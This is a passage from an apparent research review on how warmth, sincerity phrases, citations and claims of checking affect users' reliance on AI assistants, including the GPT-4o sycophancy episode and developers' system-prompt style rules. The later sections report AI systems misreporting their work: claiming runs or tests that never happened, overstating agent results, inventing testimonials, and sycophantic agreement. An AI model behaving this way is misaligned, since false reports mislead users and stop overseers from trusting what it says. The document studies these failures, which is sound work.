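The results on checking are less informative because participants' habits varied so much. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 for none, so the study could easily have missed a substantial effect of tone on checking. The statistical models for agreement adjust for ratings that participants gave after seeing the replies, such as how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. If the warm tone changed those ratings, the adjustment could distort the estimated effect of tone on agreement.

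Yazan and colleagues think warmth influences users without their noticing. When participants were asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its tone. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against, including one who called the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

A larger experiment found a similar shift in both directions. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults six questions about which of two countries had the larger population. After each choice, an AI recommended the other country, and participants could switch. The neutral AI recorded the choice and made its recommendation. The warm AI first said the choice was understandable and acknowledged the participant's perspective.

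The warm version multiplied the odds of switching from a right answer to a wrong one by 1.5, and from a wrong answer to a right one by 1.8. The two effects did not differ significantly. If 40% of people would make each kind of switch without the warm version, about 50% and 55% would make them with it. At those rates, the warm version does more good than harm when the AI is right in more than about 41% of its disagreements with the user, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

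However, Mizrak and colleagues changed several things at once. The warm message was friendlier, longer and more personal, and it validated the user's reasoning before contradicting it. Saying "I can see why you chose that" may make it easier for users to back down without embarrassment, which a greeting doesn't do.

### An experiment in which warmth made an AI less persuasive

The results of *Personalized to Persuade* seem to point the other way. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, both before and after talking to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

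The assistant had the same counterarguments for everyone. For some participants it was warm, with an opening such as "Great question" and several emojis. For others it explained its points through the participant's own job, studies or hobbies. The rest got both treatments or neither.

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made this drop 7.16 points smaller, and the personal explanations alone made it 7.06 points smaller. With both, the drop was within 3.6 points of the plain assistant's, which was not a significant difference. Decisions barely varied between groups. In each, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

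The 7-point effect is not very secure. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a standardised effect of 0.20, but the estimate for warmth was 0.15. When a significant effect is smaller than a study could reliably detect, the estimate is often too large. The effect of warmth alone stopped being significant once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the replies, though the tone had changed both. Because nobody in the story had the right answer, the experiment could measure how far people followed the assistant, but not whether they over-relied on it.

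### Why the experiments seem to conflict

| Experiment | Warm wording | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| REL-A.I. | One greeting, on half of the replies | Slightly more reliance |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Praise, emojis, emotional words and a friendly closing | More agreement, whether the answer was right or wrong |
| *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* | Validation of the user's own choice | More switching, whether the advice was right or wrong |
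| *Personalized to Persuade* | Praise and emojis | No detectable change |

A single greeting may have had little effect in REL-A.I. because it added too little warmth. That can't explain why decisions didn't change in *Personalized to Persuade*, where the assistant added praise and emojis to every reply.

The assistant's apparent motive is a better candidate explanation. The Harborview assistant was arguing a case against experts and closed its replies by urging participants to think again about the budget. Praise from someone who is trying to change your mind can look like a tactic, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts, whereas a chatbot that answers a question about plant diversity has no obvious reason to flatter. Yazan and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it fits the enthusiastic forum author whom German students found manipulative. But mentioning a participant's hobbies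 as well should then have made the assistant look even more manipulative, and instead it restored most of the lost persuasion. The researchers also suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, but that doesn't explain the effect of mentioning hobbies either.

The results conflict much less if we compare only what people did. The 7-point drop was in confidence in the experts, which is an attitude. None of the four experiments found that warm wording made people significantly less likely to act on an AI's answer. The lack of an effect on decisions in Harborview is weak evidence against a modest effect, because the groups were small. Judging from the percentages, each group had only 70 to 75 people who had first approved the budget and could therefore switch to the assistant's side. The margin of error on a difference between two groups of that size is about 16 percentage points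 either way, so a 10-point rise like the one in the population task could easily have gone undetected.

Warm wording probably makes people somewhat more willing to accept what an assistant tells them. The effect is probably negligible for one greeting and perhaps 10 percentage points for praise, emojis and validation together. It could be smaller or reversed when the assistant is visibly trying to persuade.

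### Models retrained to be warm

The evidence that friendliness makes the answers themselves worse comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies, and put the same questions to the original and retrained versions of each.

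| Questions | What they test | Increase in error rate after warm training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warm training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say in a press release that warmer chatbots are up to 30% less accurate. Those figures presumably describe the worst combinations of model, task and conversation, and the average is a better guide to the effect on a typical question.

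The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models explain that this is a myth, but a warm model might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" Deleting the friendly words would not correct that reply, because the claim itself has changed.

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the user said. Ibrahim and colleagues added to each question a sentence that expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model or the stakes involved. In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

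| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 percentage points |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness changed the gap significantly, but anger, happiness and closeness did not. This suggests that, along with the tone, the models had learned the human habit of softening the truth for someone who is upset, which is common in text written by people. The results for wrong beliefs are direct evidence of sycophancy, because the researchers compared each model's answers to the same question with and without the belief, so a question that the model gets wrong either way doesn't count towards the difference.

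Retraining a model on almost anything can damage it, so the researchers tested whether warmth itself caused the extra errors. They retrained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of them. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter than the originals' (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

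The comparison with models trained to be cold rules out damage from retraining in general. It can't show which part of the warm style caused the harm, because the two styles differ in directness as well as friendliness. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals, so GPT-4o may sometimes have softened a claim while making the tone warmer, which would have trained the warm models to be vague as well as warm.

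This kind of warmth also has little in common with openers like "Great question! 🌿". An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which forbid emojis and nearly all greetings and ask for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. The study therefore provides little evidence about a model that only adds an opening compliment to its usual answers.

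Developers can also make a model warmer without retraining it, by asking for warmth in the system prompt. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the original models the same instructions in this way, accuracy fell less than it had after retraining, and less consistently. It still dropped by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a wrong belief. An instruction about tone can therefore change what a model claims, at least in these models, which developers have since replaced.

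No users took part in the study, so it can't show how many of the extra mistakes people would catch. For a rough comparison with the experiments on wording, suppose that an assistant gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and that users accept 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording, original model | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| One greeting added (effect from REL-A.I.) | 20 | 61.7% | 12.3 |
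| Praise, emojis and validation added (10-point effect) | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Plain wording, but the answers of a warm-trained model | 27.4 | 60% | 16.5 |
| Praise, emojis and validation, and the answers of a warm-trained model | 27.4 | 70% | 19.2 |

On these assumptions, training a model to be warm does more harm than warm wording does, because the extra errors it causes have no offsetting benefit. Warm wording leads users to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, which partly or wholly offsets the harm.

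### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested tone and content separately. The distinction matters for style rules, and people often mistake sycophancy for a matter of tone because flattery sounds friendly.

They first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. Across several sets of questions, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster, mentioned in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, had left their rubbish in a park that had no bins. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

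The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read an AI's reply. The reply either took their side or agreed with the forum, and it was either warm and humanlike or neutral and machine-like. In the park case, the four versions might read as follows (the wording is invented).

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
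|---|---|---|
| Takes the user's side | "Leaving the bag was reasonable, as there were no bins." | "Oh, I completely understand! With no bins, you did what you could." |
| Agrees with the forum | "You should have taken the bag home." | "I can tell you meant well! But I do think you should have taken it home." |

Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The second experiment used only neutral wording but told participants either that the reply came from an AI or that it came from a person. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The table shows the effect of replies that took the user's side.

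| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Tone had no significant effect on either rating, whether or not the reply took the user's side. A machine-like reply that told people they had done nothing wrong was about as misleading as a friendly one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to reduce the harm. Labelling the reply as AI-written didn't reduce it either.

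The live chat is closest to real use, but the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models could have differed there in more than whose side they took. In an exploratory analysis in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, the sycophantic model less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Part of the harm may come from such omissions, which a style rule about greetings or praise would not fix.

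When the replies were sycophantic, participants trusted the model more, were more willing to use it again and, in the preprint's two experiments, rated the replies about 9% higher in quality. A developer who trains a model on such ratings would reward the content that misled people, even if every reply had the same neutral tone.

The result that tone had no significant effect doesn't contradict the finding that warm wording made people more willing to accept factual answers. The participants here were judging conduct, where the only standard was what forum users thought. Tone could also have had a small effect, since an effect as small as the one on factual answers could be hard to see beside a 2-point change on a seven-point scale.

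### When a warm answer is also correct

An assistant might reply, "Great question! 🌿 It's Colombia. Happy to tell you more!" The answer is right, and the tone is as warm as any in the experiments. In both *The Decision to Verify* and the population task, people seemed readier to accept right answers when the AI was warm, though the effect in *The Decision to Verify* narrowly missed significance. Based on this evidence about wording, the warm tone makes a user who half remembered the answer as Venezuela a little more likely to accept the right answer.

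Any harm comes from using the same warm words on every answer, because "Great question!" makes the user more willing to accept a wrong answer such as Venezuela too. A run of warm, correct answers could also make someone careless about the next one, but none of these experiments tested that.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results give no reason to object to the reply either, because they counted wrong answers and this reply is correct. They found that a model trained for warmth gives correct replies less often. That is a reason to object to the training, and it would still apply if someone removed the friendly words from every reply afterwards. The sycophancy experiments included a similar reply, which warmly told people they were in the wrong. Its warmth made no significant difference to how people judged themselves.

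The case is harder when the user has already said, "I think it's Venezuela." A good reply might be, "I can see why you'd think so, but it's Colombia." The warm AI in the population task worded its disagreements much like this, and people who started with the wrong answer were more likely to correct it with the warm version than with the neutral one. But warm training also did some of its worst damage in this situation. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm-trained models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', often because they told the user that the wrong answer was right.

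## Phrases that claim evidence or checking

Unlike "Great question!", the phrases "experts agree" and "I double-checked this" can be false. "Experts agree that it's Venezuela" claims both that the answer is Venezuela and that experts agree on it, and either claim could be wrong. "I double-checked this" is false if the assistant didn't check. A researcher could test whether experts agree by searching the literature, and whether the assistant checked by reading a log of its actions. "Honestly" also makes a claim, but candour is hard to verify.

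Assistants can offer very different amounts of support for the same answer, as these invented replies show.

| Reply | What the user gets | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Research shows that it's Colombia." | Nothing to inspect | The research may not exist |
| "A national plant survey found that it's Colombia." | Something to search for | The survey may not exist, or may have found something else |
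| The same reply with a link | A page to open | The link may be dead, or the page may not support the answer |
| The same reply with a link to a page that supports it | Evidence | The page itself may be mistaken |

A named source may be no better evidence than the phrase "research shows". Biswas and Lin give the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up. A federal court sanctioned the lawyers in 2023.

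### How often assistants name evidence without supplying it

Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 pairs of assistant answers and user replies from 98,007 conversations. Some were chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity that users had shared publicly, and the rest were ChatGPT conversations from users who had opted in to data collection. They kept the 368,644 pairs in which the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it.

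Authority wording appeared in 31.9% of these answers, about 24 times as many as included a written-out web address (1.33%). Answers with authority wording were hardly more likely than others to include an address (correlation 0.03).

The true ratio is probably lower. The researchers found authority wording by matching text patterns, and a human reviewer agreed with only about two thirds of a small sample of matches. If that rate held for all matches, the ratio would fall to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations may also lack sources that users saw on screen. No source was saved for 39.8% of the Perplexity answers with citation-like wording, but some of them may have displayed one.

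### What users do after reading such wording

A language model sorted each user's next message into one of three groups. In the examples, an assistant has said that applications close on Friday.

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Asks for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer | "Where does it say that?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or proposes a correction | "The notice says Monday." |
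| Accepting | Carries on without doing either | "Which documents do I need?" |

A message that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as challenging. One reviewer, who couldn't see the model's labels, agreed with 89% of a sample of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Overall, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

Biswas and Lin then compared what users did after answers with and without a given kind of wording, using a relative risk ratio:

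relative risk ratio for checking = (checks per acceptance after answers with the wording) / (checks per acceptance after answers without it)

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Answers that expressed uncertainty had ratios of 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging. If users made 20 checks and 20 challenges per 100 acceptances after answers without such wording, they would make about 22 checks and 21 challenges per 100 acceptances after answers with it. The ratios in the table adjust for the conversation's opening topic, answer length, the model and a few other features. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

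| Wording in the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty ("may be") | 1.10 (1.07 to 1.14) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |
| Confidence ("I am certain") | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.11) | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11) |
| Authority ("research suggests") | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.35) | 1.07 (1.04 to 1.10) |
| Advice to check the answer | 1.23 (1.18 to 1.28) | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |

Users challenged answers slightly more often when the answers contained either confident or authoritative wording, and also checked more often after authoritative wording. If such wording made users less vigilant, the ratios should be below 1. The estimate for checking after confident wording is too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

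These associations can't show what the wording caused, because nobody assigned it at random. A disputed question may lead both an assistant to cite research and a user to argue. Adjusting for topic doesn't remove this problem, since the topic labels describe only the first message of each conversation. Answers also tend to combine several kinds of wording, but the researchers analysed each kind separately.

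The associations also vary between settings. In conversations about technical help, users challenged answers less often when the answers expressed uncertainty (a ratio of 0.86), but in conversations seeking information, they challenged such answers slightly more often (1.08). In the combined data, users challenged confidently worded answers more often, but in separate analyses of 11 groups of ChatGPT versions, confident wording was associated with less checking and challenging in six groups and with more in none.

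The logs don't record clicks or searches, so someone who looks up the deadline elsewhere and then continues the conversation counts as accepting the answer. Someone who finds that the assistant was wrong and leaves doesn't appear, because every pair needs a next message. The researchers also didn't determine which answers were right, so we can't tell from the logs how many wrong answers users accepted.

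### When links help people spot mistakes

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this directly. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (it is about half). An AI answered every question and was right half of the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination. The links were real and relevant, and their content was mostly accurate.

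The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's averages, give discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c).

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

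A negative d′ means people found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones. This happened because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Links mainly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With links alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with neither links nor explanations, so links helped however often the AI was right. Adding an explanation to the links made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, adding the explanation would help only when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

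Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI gave links with a wrong answer, most people who opened at least one still accepted the answer, though they were correct more often than people who opened none (37.0% compared with 24.2%). Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because more careful people were likelier to click.

Links led participants to accept fewer wrong answers, but also made them more confident when they shouldn't have been. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants' average confidence in their own final answer was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them.

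### When a citation raises trust without supporting the answer

The links in that experiment were good, but Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also tested faulty links. They showed 4,927 Americans the answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with references and others without. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

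References raised the average trust rating by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. To test whether their quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one reference in some answers with a broken link or a link to an unrelated page. This lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant.

The paper concludes that references create trust even when they are invalid. That is reasonable, but each altered answer had only one replaced link, so participants may have been responding to the remaining references. The effect of references was also small. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone accepted a wrong answer because of a bad citation.

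One group in the same experiment saw no references but first read a description of Google's AI search, which said that high-quality web results supported the AI's output and also listed some limitations. Their trust was no higher than that of people who read no description (a difference of −0.011 points). The listed limitations may have cancelled out any effect of this general assurance of evidence, which also didn't appear in the answers themselves as "research shows" would.

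Completely irrelevant citations do seem to reduce trust somewhat. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random pages that the system had found for other people's questions.

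Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers less when the citations were random than when they were relevant. Every citation in the random condition was random, so the problem was probably easier to notice than one bad citation among several good ones.

However, participants moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). When they did this with random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, which was not a significant difference. In this small sample, then, random citations did not raise ratings once someone had inspected them. But people who inspect citations may be more sceptical to begin with, so what they found may not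 explain their lower trust.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chat systems and also found that people rarely checked references. People used references most in ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high, even with systems that had less accurate references.

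A link can therefore help users who read the page, but also reassure users who don't. Good links reduced over-reliance in the one experiment here that measured it. None of these studies tested whether bad links increase over-reliance, or what effect "research shows" has without a link.

### Reports of checks that never happened

Assistants also make false claims about their own work. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of models' answers for claims that they had run a program. Two experts confirmed ten cases in which the model reported a completed run that never happened. The search relied on particular wordings, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

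Many recent examples involve AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogued false claims in agents' reports and found that 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. In 56, the agent treated a finished step or a limited check as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent reported that a program should "start normally", although its test hadn't used the program's actual services.

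A partial check like that is harder to classify than an invented one. The test was real, so "I tested it" would be literally true, but the user would believe something the test didn't show. "I double-checked this" has the same problem, since it could mean that the assistant opened an independent source or only reread its own answer.

Agents also invent outside evidence for their claims. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes Claude models whose emails included made-up teacher testimonials and usage figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful emails.

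Some models make unsupported claims much more often than others. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model that had access to tools made them in 33 of 512 final answers, while a Gemma model made none. According to Anthropic's own report, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of test cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. A low rate in one test doesn't rule out the problem elsewhere. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Fable 5 presented three invented claims about a research project in the same tone as accurate tables of results.

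The causes are less certain. Halstead and Westover note that a model that claims to have done something beyond its abilities may be making an honest error, trying to please the user or deliberately deceiving them, though they found signs of intentional deception in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training rewards work that looks finished. On hard tasks, claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it, and a grader who can't tell the difference may prefer a false report of success to an honest report of partial work. The paper didn't test this explanation, but OpenAI gave a similar one in 2025 for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions.

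### Why truthfulness comes before style

An assistant might write "I ran the tests and they all pass" when it ran none. A rule against credibility-signaling phrases might shorten this to "The tests all pass", which is still false. Deleting the whole sentence would remove the lie but leave the user with untested code. If the assistant did run the tests, deleting the sentence would hide something the user needs to know. An editor can't tell from the wording alone whether the sentence is true, and therefore whether it helps or harms the user.

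*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's definition of honesty, which includes truthfulness and non-deception. Truthfulness means asserting only what one believes to be true, which rules out claiming to have run a test that was never run. Presenting a narrow test as proof that everything works would violate non-deception, which means not creating false impressions, including through framing.

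False claims of checking can mislead even a sensible user. Suppose an assistant's unchecked answers are right 65% of the time, and a real check raises this to 85%. With the points used earlier (10 for accepting a right answer, −10 for accepting a wrong one and 4 for looking it up), the user should look up unchecked answers and accept checked ones. If half of the assistant's claims to have checked are false, answers with the claim are right only 75% of the time. Accepting them still earns 5 points on average, more than looking them up, so the user's best policy is the same. But 25 of every 100 accepted answers are now wrong, instead of 15.

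Developers can often catch such reports by comparing them with a log of what the assistant did, but they can't check "honestly" this way. They can also make the check happen. The Qwen model in *Why Didn't It Check?* corrected all 33 of its unsupported claims when it received evidence against them, but none when it received a response that contained no information.

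## What developers' style rules say

Developers deal with phrases such as "honestly" through style rules, which they often write into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that Anthropic is the only major AI lab that publishes these prompts for its consumer chat products. Most of the rules that outsiders can read word for word are therefore Anthropic's.

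### The rule against "honestly"

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), dated 1 September, instructs Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The reason given is that Claude is "honest by default" and can state its point directly, whereas these words "come off as disingenuous". Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 System Prompts* (2026) contain the same wording in all three versions, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November.

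Anthropic's reason is about how the words sound, and it resembles Grice's idea that an unneeded assurance makes listeners wonder why the speaker gave it. If Anthropic is right, "Honestly, it's Venezuela" makes users more suspicious of the wrong answer, and deleting "honestly" would make them a little more likely to accept it. The rule would then protect Claude's credibility more than the user. Anthropic comes closer to the worry about over-reliance in one clause, where it tells Claude to state its point "rather than trying to convince the person" with such words. But it doesn't mention wrong answers there or cite evidence about what users do.

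"Straightforward" differs from the other two words because it describes difficulty rather than candour. The claim "the fix is straightforward" can be false, and a user who believes it may skip a check.

On 30 October, Anthropic added a paragraph on plain writing to the Opus 5 prompt. It lists "worth noting" and "honest caveat" as stock phrases to avoid, along with asides between dashes and "not X, but Y" constructions. The aim is for Claude to write "the way a knowledgeable person would talk". The prompt therefore treats the phrases as bad stylistic habits, like the dashes. A model that follows the rule can still give a caveat without calling it honest.

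The table sets out what the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November contains on each kind of phrase.

| Kind of phrase | Rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity markers | Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "honest caveat" | They sound disingenuous or mannered |
| Confidence markers | No rule against "definitely" or "I'm certain", but no confident recommendations on legal or financial questions | People should make their own informed decisions |
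| Hedges | Say so when unsure of a recalled fact, and suggest a web search, but keep caveats brief | Long replies overwhelm people |
| Warm wording | Use a warm tone | None |
| Authority phrases | None | None |

Anthropic's word list covers the kind of phrase that researchers have tested least in AI answers, and leaves out "definitely". The omission may matter little, because Sadi and colleagues found that models rarely wrote such words in short factual replies.

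The instruction to admit uncertainty is the most likely to affect over-reliance, since first-person hedges led people to accept fewer wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. That instruction appears in a passage about events after the model's training data ends, so it may have less influence on answers about plant diversity. The hedges in the medical experiment were only a few words long, so they fit the request for brief caveats, though that request could still discourage hedging.

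### How the rules came and went

Earlier prompts dealt with wrong answers more directly. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, an archive that runs to April 2026, includes a July 2024 prompt for Claude Opus 3. It required Claude to end any detailed reply about a very obscure subject with a reminder that it might "hallucinate", meaning invent facts. A prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku also required a reminder to double-check any papers or books Claude cited. The May 2025 prompt for Opus 4 no longer required either reminder.

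The 3.5 Haiku prompt also contained an earlier version of the "honestly" rule. It listed ten phrases to avoid, including "I need to be honest" and "I aim to be direct with you", and banned any caveat about Claude's "own purported directness or honesty". The only reason it gave was that such caveats were unnecessary.

In its 22 May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic instructed the model never to open a reply by describing a question or idea as good, great, fascinating or anything else positive. This rule would remove "Great question!" even from a correct answer. Anthropic kept it in a later 2025 prompt and added a broader rule against sycophancy, which barred agreeing with dubious claims out of politeness. Neither rule is in the November 2025 prompt for Opus 4.5. In that prompt, Anthropic asks for a warm tone in general, whereas for Opus 4 it had asked for warmth only in casual, emotional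 or advice-seeking conversations.

The "honestly" rule first appeared in the Opus 4.6 prompt of 5 February 2026, with no stated reason. The table traces this rule and two others. The last column refers to a paragraph about not fostering "over-reliance on Claude".

| Prompt | Bans opening praise | Bans "honestly" | Has the "over-reliance" paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Yes | No | No |
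| Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | No | No | No |
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | No | Yes, no reason given | No |
| Sonnet 4.6, 17 February 2026 | No | Yes, no reason given | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | No | No | No |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | No | Yes, with a reason | No |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | No | Yes, with a reason | No |
| Opus 5, 30 October and 9 November 2026 | No | Yes, with a reason and more phrases | No |

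The ban on "honestly" and the "over-reliance" paragraph address different problems and have been added and removed independently, although Fable 5.1 gained the first and lost the second in the same revision. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 System Prompts* (2026), the paragraph is about people who rely on Claude for company or emotional support, and it does not address wrong answers. It tells Claude to encourage other sources of support where appropriate, and not to thank people merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking.

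Anthropic didn't explain the deletion. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, the technology writer Drew Breunig (2026) guesses that the paragraph may have made Claude end conversations abruptly or reduced how much people used the product. Anthropic kept a narrower rule that Claude shouldn't ask users to stay when they are ready to leave.

Breunig reads the ban on "honestly" as a "hot fix", a quick patch for a fault the developer would rather have removed in training. He supposes that the overuse was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or that someone reported it too late. In April, Willison similarly guessed that the rule had disappeared from the Opus 4.7 prompt because the new model no longer had the habit. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes the rule's return as a response to a common complaint about Claude's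 style.

Both writers are outsiders inferring motives from the text, but the rule's history mostly supports them. The rule was added for one model, dropped for the next and restored for a later one, so it seems meant to correct the habits of particular models. But Breunig compared only Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, which makes the rule look newer than it is. Anthropic had been trying to suppress claims of honesty since the 3.5 Haiku prompt, so it probably dislikes them in general and also sometimes needs to correct a particular model.

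### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Anthropic's ban on opening praise came less than four weeks after a flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made headlines. OpenAI released that version on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Anthropic didn't say whether the incident influenced its rule.

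OpenAI said on 2 May that it thought several changes to the model's training had together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest the same risk.

OpenAI's checks before release hadn't stopped the sycophantic model. It did well on automated tests, and people who tried it in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Afterwards, the company said that in its safety reviews it would treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release.

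A ban on "great question" would not have fixed the most serious of these replies, such as the one that supported stopping medication. In August 2025, after users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI announced that the model would be warmer, with touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Anthropic had banned the same kind of opener three months earlier.

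### How OpenAI ranks confident and hedged answers

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. The 2025 editions include a section against sycophancy, under which the model should give criticism when users ask for it and should not change its factual answers to suit them. The editions address confidence by ranking outcomes rather than listing words. From best to worst, the outcomes are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

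The ranking favours calibration, but it doesn't settle when to hedge. Suppose that the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −L, where L is the penalty for a confident wrong answer, and that the model has a probability p of being right. The average scores are then:

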